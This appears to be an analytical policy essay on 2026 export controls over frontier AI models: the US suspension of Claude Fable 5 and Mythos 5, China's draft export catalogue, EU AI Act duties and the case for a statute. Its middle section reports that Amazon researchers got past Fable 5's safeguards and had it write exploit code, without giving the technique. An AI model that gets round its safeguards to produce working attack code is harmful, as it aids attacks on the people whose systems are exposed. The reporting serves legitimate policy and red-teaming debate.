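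Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who they were. Customer accounts show an email address and a means of payment. Even a passport would not always have shown whether the letter covered someone, because export law does not treat permanent residents as foreign. Many users also reached the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses to look for sales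 platforms, coding tools and agents that might pass a foreign employee's request to one of the models unnoticed. Anthropic shut down both models for every customer and left its older ones running.

The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to find and repair flaws.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

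Anthropic argued that this was far too little to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Weaker models found the same flaws. The company later tested eight other models on the single exploit, and all of them reproduced it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company said that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, developers could hardly release new models.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, and the government has not published its side. Officials could reasonably have worried about what else might get through the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so the safeguards were all that separated the public from the best hacking model on sale. But that worry better justifies a closer inspection of the safeguards than a worldwide ban on foreigners. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old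 and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

### Eighteen days later

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, but the classifier also interrupted harmless programming more often. On 26 June a second letter allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

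*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, that lists Lutnick's conditions for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

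Anthropic published a longer list of its own. It promised government testers early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside them, computing power for joint research, and quick warning of serious bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft asks four things:

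- How far does the bypass take a user beyond tools that are already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it unlock?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can someone else discover or obtain the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first of these, so a shared scale might have prevented the suspension, or at least given the two sides specific points to disagree about. But developers drafted the scale, and a government might reasonably treat a bypass that works only sometimes as more serious than they would.

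After this episode, the voluntary system looked less voluntary. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had requested the limit, though no published order required it. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight. It described the limit as a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reports. By October the government was also helping Anthropic vet applicants for its least restricted access tier.

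### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among them.

One ban covers AI that generates malicious code and automatically alters it to avoid detection. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban applies only if the technology meets certain technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people discover vulnerabilities would need only a licence. The drafters treated attacking systems differently from finding flaws in them, roughly as Tencent did when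 it chose the training data for Hy4.

The draft would also require licences for the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models, whatever they are good at. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, of which a model need meet only one: 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, two trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten best. In October no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first, while four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is very loose because it counts general performance, special skills, safety, efficiency and how often people use a model, and it names no organisation to do the ranking.

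The ministry softened the draft for open models. It does not cover anything already public, and companies that publish a covered model's weights would automatically get a licence. Xinhua, the state news agency, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that selling foreigners online access to a model in the licensed category would not count as an export, although installing the same model on a foreign customer's computers would.

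China had not adopted the list by early December, as far as the published record shows. The consultation closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the final scope is still to be decided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, calls it a proposal. But one part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. Companies must judge for themselves whether their product is on the list.

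The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and stop attackers from getting dangerous tools. It probably has other motives too, since the same announcement covers solar panels, and ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. An export ban suits that motive because it keeps a tool from foreigners without preventing anyone in China from using it.

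### Europe's duty to assess the risk

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers regardless of their customers' nationality. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models.

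A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a developer can meet them. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated attacks, whether by making them much easier for newcomers or by greatly increasing the damage skilled attackers can do. The code's examples include automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits.

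Signatories define risk levels in advance, measure each model against them, and usually bring in outside evaluators. They send the Commission's AI Office a report by the time they release the model, and they may go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They have two days to report that a model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights.

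Meta refused to sign the code, which is voluntary, but the Act is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

A European regulator therefore has the power that Commerce used in June, and a more orderly process for using it. But no official has to approve a model before its release, and the code does not specify what level of hacking ability is unacceptable. The developer sets its own levels and makes the first judgement, as it does under OpenAI's framework. The Commission can overrule that judgement, most likely after the model is on sale.

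### What can export law reach?

Export law grew up around crates and blueprints, and it fits some ways of sharing a model much better than others.

| | US practice before June 2026 | The June letter | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses a hosted model | Not an export | Licence needed | Not an export, for models in the licensed category |
| A company sends private weights abroad | No special rule in force | Licence needed | Licence needed above the thresholds |
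| A company publishes weights | Generally outside the rules | Did not arise | Automatic licence |
| A foreign employee uses controlled technology at home | An export | Licence needed | Not among the listed cases |

The United States' legal authority is most doubtful for the hosted model. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software on somebody else's computer is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that legislators thought it lacked that power. Commerce could reply that Fable 5 differs from an online spreadsheet because its answers may be working attack code. That would be an argument for controlling those answers, but the letter controlled all use of the model by foreigners,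 including uses unrelated to hacking.

Export law fits private weights better, since sending the file abroad is like taking a blueprint out of the country. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. US export controls cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. The US government could try to stop an American company before it published, but the company would probably cite *Bernstein*. The comparison would be imperfect, because the judges in that case protected source code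 on the grounds that people write and read it to communicate, and no person writes a model's weights or can read them.

The rule about foreign employees has long applied to controlled technology, but it is awkward for AI companies. *Under the Radar* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, says that foreigners make up more than half of the researchers at the leading AI companies. If applied strictly, the June letter would have kept many of the people who built the models from working on them, perhaps including some who could repair the safeguards.

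The institute also found a large gap in the policy. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a foreign employee barred from both could have kept using a stronger model that Anthropic had not announced. The institute estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of any model available to the public. It wants companies to tell the government as soon as any model, finished or not, matches their best on the classified tests. The events of July support this, because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face and a review before release would have come too late.

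### Who decides, and who can object?

Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The agency has the expertise, but its work also includes breaking into foreign computers. It kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry secret so it could use it for spying. It may therefore want a capable model kept from rivals and available to its own staff, whether or not this makes hospitals safer. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot see what the threshold is or whether two companies' models were held to the same one.

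In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Secretary made the judgement instead, ten days after the order and outside its procedure. The case began with a report from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and also develops its own. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but if a company can get another company's product taken off the market within days by sending a report, somebody will eventually do so in bad faith.

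Anthropic received no notice or hearing. Appeals under the export rules normally go to an under secretary in the same department, who would have had to overrule his own boss. Going to court is also harder than usual, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the main statute people use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff can still claim that an official violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress granted.

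Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, did sue. It asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. That argument is a serious one, because the Act ties interim controls to technologies that agencies have identified through a process with public comment, and a judge might ask whether these models ever went through that process. But the government withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The *Bernstein* litigation ended for much the same reason. Without a ruling, the next company to receive such a letter may know no more about its rights than Anthropic did.

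### The case for a statute

Anthropic complained about the June letter but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, and later added that the rules should apply equally to all leading developers. This position is partly self-interested, since a large company can afford to comply and would like its competitors bound too, but it is still sensible. If a company misjudges a model's hacking ability, most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to take the risk, and a voluntary scheme does not bind developers that decline to join.

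Congress could pass a law with the safeguards that the judges in *Bernstein* found missing. The law could state in general terms what a model must be able to do before officials may act. It could require officials to give written reasons and to show any secret evidence to lawyers with security clearance. An emergency order could expire after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. In June, that would have brought the Amazon report before a judge while the models were still switched off. Mayer Brown's more modest suggestion needs no new law. Commerce could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, as it sometimes does for new technologies, so that every developer knows them before a release.

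Opponents of state gatekeeping can accept all this and still expect bad results. A gatekeeper gets the blame for an attack it failed to prevent, but very little for a flaw that nobody found because the best model was unavailable, so it will tend to refuse access. A government can also use this power to reward friends or to bargain. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off a model a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build its own models. A foreign hospital that has lost its AI system overnight may choose a Chinese open-weight model next time, creating the dependence that Joshua Saxe fears.

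The June episode gives these critics some good evidence. The suspension took the strongest model away from people who were repairing software, while the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws, remained available to anyone. Encryption controls had the same defect once foreign products were good enough.

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did, so requiring permission in advance adds less safety for hosted models. It may be enough for a government to have the power to suspend a model, provided it gives reasons and allows a quick appeal. Nobody can recall published weights, so any review has to happen before publication. National law is also weakest for published weights, since a developer in another country can publish an equally good model the following month. China's draft would give its own developers an automatic licence to do so.
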